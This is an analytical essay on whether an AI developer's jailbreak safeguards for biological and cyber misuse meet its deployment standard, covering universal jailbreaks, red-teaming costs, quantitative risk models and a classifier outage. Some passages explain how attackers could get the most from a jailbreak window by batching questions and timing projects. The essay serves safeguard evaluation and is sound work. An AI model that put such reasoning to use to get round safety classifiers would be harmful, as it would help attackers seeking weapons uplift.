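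Frequent changes to safeguards usually help the defender, but they can also weaken protection. For example, a July 2026 test of Fable 5's biology classifier would not show whether it still stopped the same attacks after Anthropic loosened it in August. Repeating a small test after each major change may work better than one long evaluation. A European standard described in iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) offers a template, since it sets the evaluators' skill levels and estimates their workload in advance.

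The hardest difference to deal with is that a safe's owner can see the hole, while a successful jailbreak may look like any other conversation, particularly if it works by making a dangerous request appear harmless. The usefulness of a time rating depends on detection. A safe that resists for thirty minutes is useful if an alarm brings the police in twenty, and a safeguard that takes 50 hours to break is useful if the developer notices the attempts during that time. If nobody notices, the attacker spends 50 hours once and then has access for as long as the jailbreak works.

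The Common Criteria manual gives an example of how regular changes can defeat a slow attack. Changing a system's secret key makes every stolen copy of the old one useless, so if the key changes every week and stealing it takes two weeks, evaluators treat the attack as impossible. Classifier updates could have a similar effect, but less reliably, because an update may not block a jailbreak the developer doesn't know about.

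### What a deployment standard could borrow

RAND's way of describing attackers would transfer most easily to AI misuse safeguards. For example, a developer could commit to stopping a team of two experienced jailbreakers and one trained biologist who work full time for a month with $50,000 and ordinary accounts. The budget would have to include computing power for automated searches. These numbers are illustrative, and choosing real ones would require a judgement about which attackers are likely, but outsiders could dispute that judgement and design a test around it.

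A standard could borrow from the way safes are tested by giving testers the blueprints and defining failure beforehand. Anthropic already has such a definition for its bounty tests and could have written a similar one into the policy. A standard could also adopt the Common Criteria's rule that evaluators disclose attacks beyond the promised level but don't fail the product for them. Every result would need a date, a named version of the safeguards and a list of changes that require a new test.

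The Common Criteria's point values are less useful, since their drafters did not set them with jailbreaks in mind.

Anthropic declined to set a pass mark because the right one depends on its other defences. Common Criteria evaluators face the same difficulty but still give a verdict by judging whether an attack is feasible in the setting where the product will operate. A developer could likewise accept a shorter resistance time where it has shown that it detects attacks quickly.

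## Does one universal jailbreak defeat the standard?

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, including Anthropic's. If one such jailbreak is enough to fail the standard, Anthropic has probably never met it. Otherwise, a developer needs another way to determine failure, and Anthropic's policy does not set a threshold for passing.

Three main readings could fill this gap. On the zero-jailbreak reading, the developer fails the standard if any universal jailbreak works. On the availability reading, the developer fails only if effective jailbreaks are easy to get and stay usable. On the outcome reading, the developer fails only if bypasses materially raise the expected harm.

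The policy's wording matches none of these exactly, but its criteria together suggest that a single universal jailbreak would defeat the standard if a realistic attacker could get it and use it long enough to become meaningfully more dangerous.

### The case for each reading

The zero-jailbreak reading is the closest to ordinary English, since few people would call a safe robust if a single trick opened it every time. The red-teaming criterion gives it some support, because it requires that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely" to "consistently elicit" dangerous information, and a universal jailbreak would let them do that. The reading is also fairly easy to apply, because nobody has to estimate how many terrorists are looking for a jailbreak.

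However, the criteria on defence in depth, monitoring and remediation are all based on the assumption that some attacks will get through. Anthropic also acknowledged in January 2026 that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences, and said in June that full robustness to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any model. An impossible standard would not be absurd, since a developer could respond by not releasing the model. But Anthropic wrote in the policy that it believed the required safeguards were achievable, so it probably did not mean full robustness.

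The zero-jailbreak reading also treats very different flaws alike. A jailbreak that government experts find with inside help and report the same day would count as much as one that anybody can copy from a forum.

The availability reading is based on what attackers need, which avoids this problem. Someone who needs help for months gains little from a jailbreak that only a government tester knows, or from one that stops working after two days. The remediation criterion supports this reading, because requiring Anthropic to fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" makes sense only if it matters how long they last.

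But the same criterion covers "any compromises", including those that never become public. In May 2025 Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a secret, highly effective jailbreak without help, but by February 2026 it called this "plausible". It added that even extensive red-teaming finds only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, and that many of them exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing the known ones may also block some unknown ones.

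The outcome reading is closest to the policy's purpose of preventing catastrophes. The red-teaming and remediation criteria both concern what an attacker becomes able to do, so a jailbreak that gives a weapon-maker nothing useful would not violate either.

But expected harm depends on how many people want to build a weapon, as well as on an attacker's ability. If very few people want to, expected harm may be low even when the safeguards are terrible. A bypass that greatly helped a willing attacker would still count under the policy's criteria, so the outcome reading is more lenient than the policy's text.

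The outcome reading is also the hardest to check. Anthropic gave three reasons it could not tell how much its models would help in a real attack. It doesn't know how skilled the attackers are, experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge (the ability to turn theory into practice) is, and its tests have to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique from September 2026, argues that Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk relies largely on subjective evidence and needs independent verification.

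Three invented cases show where the readings disagree.

| Case | Zero-jailbreak reading | Availability reading | Outcome reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government tester finds an effective universal jailbreak, and the developer fixes it within a week | Fails | Meets the standard | Meets the standard |
| An effective universal jailbreak is public for six months, but the model's answers add little to what is already online | Fails | Fails | Meets the standard |
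| Someone finds an effective universal jailbreak, keeps it secret and sells it to a capable weapons group | Fails | Meets the standard | Fails |

The secret sale is the hardest case for the availability reading. Almost nobody can get the jailbreak, but the few who can include the person the safeguards had to stop. Availability is useful evidence about how much attackers can do, but it can't replace a judgement about the attackers themselves.

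### Harm that adds up and harm that doesn't

Measuring availability works best for scaled misuse, where harm adds up over many uses. Suppose fraudsters with a jailbroken model steal $5 million a day. If the developer fixes the jailbreak after two days instead of ten, victims lose $10 million instead of $50 million. The developer can also learn from the early losses. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes how the company disrupted operations that included hacking and scams, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

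In summer 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks that gives higher scores to techniques that work on many tasks. It reasoned that an attacker can use these techniques to hit many targets or repeat an attack at scale, and so do far more damage than with a technique that works once.

Biological weapons fit this pattern poorly, because a single success may be a catastrophe. Anthropic similarly expected that chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic scale, which would give defenders chances to detect them. It prioritized biological threats that could cause a pandemic, because the expected harm is large even if few people try. It cited estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost economic output. A 1 per cent chance of a similar event has an expected cost of $138 billion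 in lost output alone.

Fixing a jailbreak quickly still helps, because it lowers the chance that any attacker succeeds. But the developer may not see a series of small losses that would show its safeguards are failing. A low average rate of misuse is therefore not very reassuring if one project can still get all the help it needs.

### One day in five to ten

In its May 2025 Safeguards Report, Anthropic said it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. "Publicly known" meant that people could readily find the jailbreak by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak", so the estimate excludes jailbreaks that their finders keep secret.

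Anthropic did not publish a calculation behind the estimate, but it gave several reasons for expecting such jailbreaks to be rare:

- Its red-teaming suggested that effective jailbreaks against the classifiers were hard to find.
- Few people had much reason to look for one, because the classifiers blocked only a small range of uses and legitimate users could apply for exemptions.
- The bug bounty, threat intelligence and continued red-teaming would probably alert Anthropic to any that appeared.
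- Anthropic could often fix them quickly. It needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, though putting it into service could take days.
- Each fix would also help against other attacks, so the safeguards would improve over time.

The reason about incentives is doubtful, because jailbreakers like Pliny attack new models for the challenge. The other reasons are plausible, but they depend on Anthropic hearing about a public jailbreak soon after it appears.

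The estimate also depends on Anthropic's assumptions that attackers need long-term help and want the kinds of weapons its classifiers cover. Anthropic thought these assumptions were "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk" but recognised they were uncertain.

The estimate allows for quite a lot of failure. One usable day in every five to ten would give attackers 37 to 73 usable days a year. If each public jailbreak lasts five days, that means a new one every 25 to 50 days. A single bypass that took two months to fix would use up most or all of the year's total. Anthropic planned for some repairs this slow, expecting that sophisticated attacks would require weeks or months of work on new defences.

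Classifier failures would add to the total. Anthropic said that if its output classifiers were down and harmful queries got answers, it would treat that period as similar to one with a public jailbreak, but worse. It expected such periods to be rare, but the company later disclosed an eleven-month gap, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

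### What could an attacker do with 9 to 18 days?

If jailbreaks were available one day in ten, a 90-day project would have 9 usable days on average. If they were available one day in five, it would have 18. Whether this is enough depends more on when those days fall and how the attacker uses them than on the average number.

Suppose every tenth day is usable. Each 90-day project then gets nine usable days, with only short waits between them. Now suppose the year has the same number of usable days, about 37, but they come in a single block. Only about 35 per cent of projects that start on a random date would overlap with the block, but those would get an average of 26 consecutive usable days. More projects would overlap with it if attackers waited for a public jailbreak before starting.

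Attackers also keep the answers they get before Anthropic fixes a jailbreak. The fix only stops them from using that jailbreak to get more, so an attacker may need access on far fewer days than the project lasts.

Attackers can also save up their questions. If a jailbreak works without changes and each answer takes ten minutes, an attacker could ask 40 questions in under seven hours. One usable day would then be enough, and the other 8 to 17 days would add little.

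Much depends on whether the jailbreak works without changes. If every question took three hours, the minimum for the last question in the public challenge, 40 questions would take twelve ten-hour days. That would be too long for an attacker with 9 usable days but not for one with 18.

Some questions only come up during the work, such as when a laboratory step fails. An attacker can't prepare these in advance and has to wait for the next usable day. If usable days fall at random, the average wait is ten days when one day in ten is usable, and five days when one in five is. An attacker who gets stuck six times would lose 30 to 60 days, so a 90-day project would take 120 to 150 days. That delay is substantial, but a patient attacker could accept it.

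The estimate therefore implies strong protection only against attackers who need access on many separate days. Even if just one day in ten is usable, an attacker who needs a single day has about a 96 per cent chance of getting one within 30 days, assuming usable days fall at random (1 − 0.9³⁰). This is hard to reconcile with the red-teaming criterion, which requires that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely" to succeed.

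But Anthropic described the estimate as an upper limit and, as of February 2026, knew of no public universal jailbreak since the launch. It also expected jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse, so a day with a working jailbreak would be less useful to an attacker than it sounds.

### How much do jailbroken answers lose?

Anthropic's evidence that jailbreaks degrade answers comes partly from the public challenge on chemical weapons questions. The automatic grader awarded points for details that a helpful-only model often includes. Across the eight questions, the average scores of jailbroken answers that passed total 38.7 points, compared with about 56 for the helpful-only model. The jailbroken answers therefore had roughly 69 per cent as much of this detail.

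Anthropic thought that much of this gap probably came from the rules of the challenge. Participants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed, so they had no reason to improve their answers. The scores support this explanation, since the average jailbroken answer was within 0.2 points of the pass mark on six of the eight questions. The jailbreaks may therefore have been capable of producing much better answers than the scores show.

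Two questions do not fit the pattern. On the second question, jailbroken answers scored higher than the helpful-only model's, at 4.8 points to 4.4. On the sixth, they beat the pass mark by two points but reached only 6.0, compared with 9.6 for the helpful-only model. The sixth question is better evidence that jailbroken answers lose detail, but it is only one question. The grader also counted details without measuring how much each one matters. An attacker could easily look up some missing details, while the lack of others might ruin the attempt.

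The uplift trial with an expert's jailbreak tested usefulness more directly, because biosecurity specialists graded the plans that novices wrote. The eight novices with the jailbreak did no better than the eight with only internet search, and the eight with a helpful-only model did significantly better than either of those groups.

With eight people per group, the trial gives good evidence that this jailbreak was much less useful than unrestricted access, but weaker evidence that it was no use at all. In groups this small, a standard statistical test reliably detects a difference only if it is at least about one and a half times the typical spread between participants. If the jailbreak's real benefit were half the typical spread, the test would detect it only about one time in seven.

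In a similar trial, according to Anthropic, plans by people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points, compared with 25 per cent for people using only the internet. A gap of 38 points is noticeable even in a small trial, but a gain of ten points could easily be hidden by random variation. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, so even a large improvement in the score did not produce a workable plan.

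The jailbreak group had an extra day, which should have helped it and so makes its poor result more convincing. But Anthropic added the day because participants had trouble accessing the model and the jailbreak tool. It did not report how many working hours they lost, so the group may not have had more working time overall. Anthropic did confirm that participants could use the tool to get relevant answers about virology, so the result was not simply due to a broken tool.

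The trial also didn't test what happens after the planning stage. Participants wrote plans over two or three days, while Anthropic's main concern is an attacker who keeps coming back for help over several months as things go wrong. A degraded answer might be more useful to someone who can try it out and report what went wrong, or it might waste weeks of that person's time.

Degradation affects the availability estimate too, because only "highly effective" jailbreaks count toward it. Anthropic acknowledged that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak's degradation is minor enough for the jailbreak to count. Without a fixed cut-off, a developer could keep its count low by deciding that each new jailbreak is not effective enough.

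Losing a fixed percentage of useful detail to a jailbreak also matters less as models improve. A 2026 model that loses a third may still help an attacker more than an unrestricted 2025 model. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It had not reached that conclusion about the models it tested in 2025, so the 2025 trial is a poor guide to how much a jailbreak of the newer model would help.

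### Could one answer be enough?

All of this assumes that universal jailbreaks are the right thing to worry about. The usual reason, which Davies gave, is that harmful processes require many interactions with a model. If a jailbreak works on only one question, an attacker with 40 questions may need 40 jailbreaks.

Mowshowitz called the emphasis on universal jailbreaks "weird" in 2025. He asked how a system that couldn't withhold the formula for one chemical weapon would withhold the many steps for something more dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that long use of a model probably raises the risk more than a single exchange. But he objected that an attacker may have only one bottleneck, or a few, and a single exchange might be enough to remove it.

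A simplified example shows when this matters. Suppose a project has ten steps and succeeds only if every step does. A novice with a 50 per cent chance at each step has about a 0.1 per cent chance overall. If a jailbreak raises the chance at one step to 95 per cent, the overall chance rises to only about 0.2 per cent. A skilled attacker with a 95 per cent chance at nine steps and a 5 per cent chance at the tenth starts with about a 3 per cent chance overall. If a jailbreak raises the chance at the tenth step to 95 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 60 per cent.

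The disagreement therefore depends largely on who the attackers are. If most are novices who need help throughout, Anthropic is right to focus on universal jailbreaks. If the main danger comes from a few skilled people who are each missing one thing, a narrow jailbreak could be just as dangerous as a universal one. Mowshowitz has some support from Anthropic itself, which wrote that AI could lower the barriers to a biological catastrophe by addressing "knowledge/skill/automation bottlenecks".

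Anthropic's main reply is that it assumes attackers benefit far more from ongoing advice than from a single conversation. It argued that the safeguards would still help if this assumption is wrong, because the classifiers are meant to block both short and long requests for dangerous help, and many jailbreaks produce lower-quality answers. It admitted that it would then be less confident in the protection.

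Anthropic also designed Fable 5's biology classifier to block some requests that are very likely harmless, which makes it harder to get even one dangerous answer just by asking. But this doesn't fully answer Mowshowitz's objection, which is about people who have a jailbreak for one question. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, pointed out that red-teamers still found non-universal jailbreaks in the tests Anthropic reported in January 2026.

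Degraded answers also hinder a skilled attacker less, because a specialist stuck on one step can often judge the answer and ask again. Each new attempt still risks detection, though an attacker with one question would probably make fewer attempts than one with 40.

Mowshowitz also objected to an argument that a model with poor strategic judgement is unlikely to give anyone much help in a single exchange. He replied that an attacker may already have a sound plan and lack only a specific piece of knowledge, which such a model might still supply.

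However, counting every narrow jailbreak as a failure would be too strict, because such jailbreaks are common and many reveal nothing important. A developer needs to distinguish a jailbreak that reveals a trivial fact from one that solves the hardest step in a weapons project, and the number of questions each jailbreak works on does not measure that difference.

For cyberattacks, Anthropic has started to make this distinction. In June 2026, after the US government restricted Fable 5 over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor, Anthropic wrote that narrow jailbreaks are typically of low to moderate severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. Its draft severity scale gives a narrow technique a low score for breadth, but Anthropic can raise the overall rating if a single output is severe enough, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The draft covers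 only cyber jailbreaks, although one severe output could matter at least as much in biology.

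## Can the standard be stated as a measured level of risk?

Anthropic expressed its interpretation of the standard in words rather than numbers because it thought nobody could confidently quantify the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe or the expected damage. In the same month, May 2025, a group that included staff of the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a method for quantifying such risks. Their paper, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), describes how a hypothetical developer could measure the effort needed to get past its safeguards, use that measurement to estimate the expected harm, and compare the estimate with a limit.

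This approach defines safeguards as "robust" if the harm they let through stays, on average, below the limit. But testing the safeguards supplies only one of the numbers needed for the calculation, and for biological weapons most of the others are guesses.

### Five steps without a pass mark

The safety case builds on earlier advice from the institute. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that developers work through five steps:

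1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the threat actors and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that block harmful output, those that keep threat actors off the system, and those that keep the other two kinds working over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks, and have third parties gather or assess some of it.
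4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim in step 1, and share the reasoning with outsiders.

A template turns the steps into specific questions for a developer to answer. Anthropic's seven criteria cover much of the same ground.

The institute did not specify how strong the evidence has to be, so a developer could complete all five steps and still choose its own pass mark. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute asked which measurements developers should use and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk, and it presented the safety case as one possible answer.

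### From hours of jailbreaking to expected harm

The developer's main claim in the safety case is that the guarded model does not raise expected large-scale harm above a threshold, which could be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices, whom they define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice's project counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

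The developer first measures the effort needed to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of requests that represent what a novice would need to ask, and red-teamers try to get the guarded model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). The scores produce a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they have fulfilled after a given amount of time.

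Several details of the test affect the curve. Banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt their search for jailbreaks, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds time to the clock whenever a ban would have happened. A second team estimates how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot use. Red-teamers may also resubmit answers to the grader every five minutes without penalty. A real attacker would lose time by acting on a wrong answer, so this rule makes the test easier than a real attack and the risk estimate more cautious.

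The red-teamers also need a reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a bonus for breaking the safeguards, avoid anyone who owns shares in the developer, and drop those who do much worse than their peers. The red-teamers could search for published jailbreaks, or buy one on a black market if a novice could afford it.

The next step converts effort into risk. The central equation is:

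p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests an attacker has completed, Q is the number they would make per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) is the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. p_post and p_pre are the attacker's chances of success after a given time with the guarded and unguarded models, respectively. In other words, safeguards slow an attacker down but don't change what they can eventually achieve.

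Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers and would ask two questions a day. This takes 20 days with an unguarded model, or 50 if getting past the safeguards adds 30 days. How much the delay helps depends on how many attackers give up during it. Suppose the same fraction gives up each day. If the average attacker lasts 60 days, about 72 per cent would still be working on day 20 and 43 per cent on day 50, so the safeguards stop about 39 per cent of the attackers who would otherwise have finished. If the average attacker lasts 15 days, the share still working falls from 26 per cent to 4 per cent, and the same safeguards stop about 86 per cent.

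In this calculation, "persistent" means how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Red-teaming cannot measure this, because paid testers have different reasons to continue than attackers do. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate it.

To get the annual risk, the developer averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience, then multiplies by the number of attempts a year and the damage per success. The model's contribution is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk without it. (The published equation for the risk without the model has an apparent misprint. It uses the unguarded model's success curve, so a guarded model could never appear to add any risk.)

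Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but believe a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, they assume that safeguards hinder attackers only by taking up their time. Some attackers would also stop for fear of arrest, so this assumption probably overstates the risk. They also assume that attackers ask the same questions in the same order as they would with an unguarded model, though a real attacker might skip questions that are hard to get past the safeguards. Letting red-teamers answer the questions in any order partly makes up for this.

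### A worked example with invented numbers

A simpler version of the calculation shows which inputs matter most:

expected added deaths a year = attempts a year × chance of bypass × added chance of success × deaths per success

The chance of bypass is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards before running out of time or money. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) defines a similar quantity for AI agents, because an ordinary success rate ignores the resources an attack takes. In Anthropic's public challenge, for example, 4 of 339 people (1.2 per cent) got the model to answer every question. Most of the others stopped early, so that figure isn't the chance of success for someone prepared to spend 50 hours.

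The numbers in the table are invented. With the central values, the result is 10 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 50 expected deaths a year, which is below an assumed limit of 100. The last column shows the result when one input changes and the others keep their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Expected added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 2 to 50 | 10 to 250 |
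| Chance of bypass | 5% | 2% to 15% | 20 to 150 |
| Added chance of success | 1 percentage point | 0.1 to 5 points | 5 to 250 |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 1,000 to 1 million | 5 to 5,000 |

Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the result, so none is inherently more important than the others. The number of deaths per success matters most here because it is the input people know least about. Any of the four could push the result over the limit while staying within its range.

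Red-teaming narrows only the range in the second row, the chance of bypass. Even if the developer knew that chance was exactly 5 per cent, the result could still range from 0.1 deaths a year, with the other three inputs at their lowest, to 125,000, with all three at their highest. Those extremes are unlikely, but better testing of the safeguards would not rule them out.

The central value can also mislead, because a developer that enters only its best guess for each input will tend to understate the risk of rare catastrophes. If a successful attack has a 90 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people and a 10 per cent chance of killing a million, the average is 109,000 deaths per success. The estimate then rises from 50 to 545 deaths a year, although the most likely death toll of a successful attack is still 10,000.

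The same calculation can be used to find how low the chance of bypass must be to meet the limit. With the other inputs at their central values, it must be below 10 per cent, or below 0.1 per cent if a successful attack would kill a million people. Safeguards that are adequate under one assumption about how many people the weapon would kill may therefore be a hundred times too weak under another.

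### Updating the estimate after release

An estimate made before release can go out of date quickly, because far more people look for jailbreaks after release. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore keeps its red team working throughout deployment and recalculates the risk as results come in. If the forecast approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

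Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure, in which a universal jailbreak makes the guarded model as helpful as the unguarded one, to check whether a one-month deadline is short enough. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers needed time to benefit from the jailbreak. They describe the one-month deadline as arbitrary and warn that it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

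In the worked example, if a public jailbreak raises the chance of bypass from 5 to 100 per cent for one month, expected deaths for that year rise from 50 to about 129, which is over the limit. This calculation is more pessimistic than the simulation because it assumes that attackers benefit immediately, but it shows that one month of failure can contribute more risk than the other eleven months combined.

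The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, or when. This is doubtful, since a widely publicised jailbreak could encourage more people to try.

Attackers may also keep their methods secret. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a commentary, argues that attackers may save jailbreaks for more capable models, much as hackers stockpile undisclosed software flaws. If so, seeing few jailbreaks after release is weak evidence that the chance of bypass is low. Continuous red-teaming helps because it does not depend on attackers revealing their jailbreaks, but the red team may not find the same ones.

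### Can anyone supply the missing numbers?

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated the risk from biological weapons using historical cases, expert judgement and base rates from comparable events. It considered a hypothetical AI system that helps science graduates plan an attack and raises by 10 percentage points the share of them able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti concluded that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which he equated to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

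Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.0085). If a typical epidemic of this kind would kill 100,000 people instead, the headline figure is about 14 times too high, even if Righetti is right about everything else.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, produced a similar increase. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities. The two studies asked different questions, since the survey was not limited to lone attackers. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both relied on expert opinion and the experts may share the same mistakes.

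Ten years without an epidemic would do little to show whether the true risk is 1 per cent a year or 0.15 per cent. The chance of getting through a decade without one is about 90 per cent at the higher risk and 98.5 per cent at the lower.

Forecasters can test their judgement on smaller questions, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage on the core tasks. Superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is a problem for the safety case, which relies on specialists for most of its inputs. The estimates did respond to evidence. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of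 a large outbreak, and their estimates moved closer together, although agreement does not make them correct.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the same basic formula (attempts × chance of success × harm) to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and finds that it works much better for cyberattacks. The paper was meant to set common capability thresholds for AI companies, but its calculation also shows how much safeguards would have to achieve.

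The calculation for cyberattacks starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By this calculation, a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year if anyone could use it through a public interface. To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards and access limits would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5 per cent of the public level, which nobody has shown that any existing safeguards do.

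Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs for AI's effects themselves and described the results as illustrative. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help, which makes the total too high. Even so, their estimate of the added harm from public access would have to be too high by a factor of 68 to fall below $1 billion. The added harm is still about $14 billion at the bottom of the cybercrime range, and about $18 billion if defenders completely offset AI's contribution to phishing and other common crimes. Their result for access limited to trusted customers is much less certain, because it depends on how well the safeguards work, and they had no measurements of that.

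For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence does not yet support a numerical threshold. Researchers can check their estimates about cybercrime against a steady supply of incidents. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do, so experts can make their estimates more careful but cannot check them against outcomes.

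This supports Anthropic's view in 2025 that the risk had no solid statistical basis. Anterola and colleagues did propose a form that a future threshold could take. Experts would estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack, especially the stages that currently stop most people, and a simulation would combine the estimates and their uncertainty. The threshold might be met, for example, if the overall chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. Nobody has yet collected the necessary estimates.

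The most important input may also differ between cyberattacks and biological attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine cyberattack scenarios and found that AI increased the estimated risk in seven. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, and none was the main cause across the scenarios. In biology, the size of the worst outcomes probably matters more.

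### Do red-teamers measure the right effort?

Developers can measure the chance of bypass better than any other input, but the measurement depends heavily on who does the testing. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models in July 2026. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model, and counted a combination as universal if it worked more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse.

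The average cost per universal jailbreak was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the combinations was universal for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so for those models Timm and colleagues could give only a minimum cost.

When experts chose the combinations, the share that worked rose from 6.3 to 77 per cent for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8 to 46 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A knowledgeable attacker would therefore need far fewer tries than the random search did. The minimum costs for the other two models also apply only to attackers who search in the same way. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which can be more powerful. The experts' combinations included no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, so $58 is a poor guide to the cost of biological misuse.

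Clymer and colleagues account for differences between testers and attackers by requiring red-teamers who are, on average, more skilled than individual novices and have at least the same resources. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a typical attacker, but a few exceptional people among thousands may matter more than the average, especially if they share what they find. Continuous testing accounts for these people only if the red team learns of their methods.

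The restriction to novices is a bigger limitation. The developer has to show separately that its AI model cannot create too much risk in any other way. That would be difficult for Anthropic's 2026 models, since the company could no longer rule out meaningful help to sophisticated users. A developer would need a second risk model for experts that assumes fewer attempts, shorter use and a higher chance of success. Clymer and colleagues also recognise that their argument is hard to make for threats that require only a few requests. They leave open the problem of threats that develop too fast for a developer to respond.

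The formula also needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023 in Anthropic's reading. Otherwise, if Grok 4.5 gave the same help for $58, Claude's calculated risk would be low even if its safeguards were poor.

### Would a verdict in words avoid the guesses?

A figure such as 12,000 deaths a year can seem more precise than it is. It looks like a measurement, and people may repeat it without the assumptions behind it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of earlier research, found that studies of AI and biological risk were often speculative or limited in their methods. Putting their conclusions into an equation does not make them more reliable. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also warn that choosing cautious values throughout could lead to false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

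They reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. This is persuasive because a developer that judges the risk without numbers has to make the same guesses. Anthropic could not have judged its obstacles "significant" enough for release without some view of how many attackers there are, how long they persist and what they could do with the model's help. If it had published those views as ranges, a critic could have changed one and seen whether the conclusion still held.

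Anthropic published an estimate of how often effective public jailbreaks would be available, but it did not connect this to an amount of harm, so readers cannot tell why having one available one day in five would be acceptable but one day in two would not. Checking whether a system was within the policy's "accepted risk range" also seems to require at least a rough number for the range.

Some useful conclusions do not depend on the least certain inputs. In the worked example, cutting the chance of bypass from 5 to 1 per cent reduces the added risk by 80 per cent, however many attackers there are and however deadly the weapon is. A developer could use this result to choose between two sets of safeguards, but not to decide whether the remaining 20 per cent is acceptable, as a deployment standard requires.

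A harder problem is that developers can adjust the guesses to get the answer they want. In the example, a 15 per cent chance of bypass gives 150 expected deaths a year, which exceeds the limit. If the developer then lowers its estimate of attempts from ten to six, the result falls to 90 and the developer passes, and nobody could prove that six is wrong. Developers can make the same kind of adjustment when the verdict is in words, where it is harder to notice, but a number may give the result more authority than it deserves.

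Developers could reduce this problem by publishing the inputs before testing begins and letting outsiders choose the ones that testing cannot measure. For biological weapons, the total would still be too uncertain to serve as a pass mark. The chance of bypass could serve as one, because red-teamers can estimate it for a stated type of attacker and budget. The guesses about attempts and harm would then determine how low that chance has to be, and critics could challenge those guesses before anyone knew whether the model had passed.

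## Did the safeguards meet the standard after deployment?

A red team can estimate how often attackers get past safeguards that are switched on. After deployment, protection also depends on whether the safeguards run everywhere, how quickly the developer repairs them, and which users it exempts. Anthropic planned for all three in its May 2025 Safeguards Report. Its Risk Reports of February and August 2026 are the main record of how those plans turned out.

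The record for ordinary accounts is fairly good. But Anthropic went about eleven months without noticing that it was running no blocking classifiers on one large stream of traffic.

### No public jailbreaks, but slow repairs

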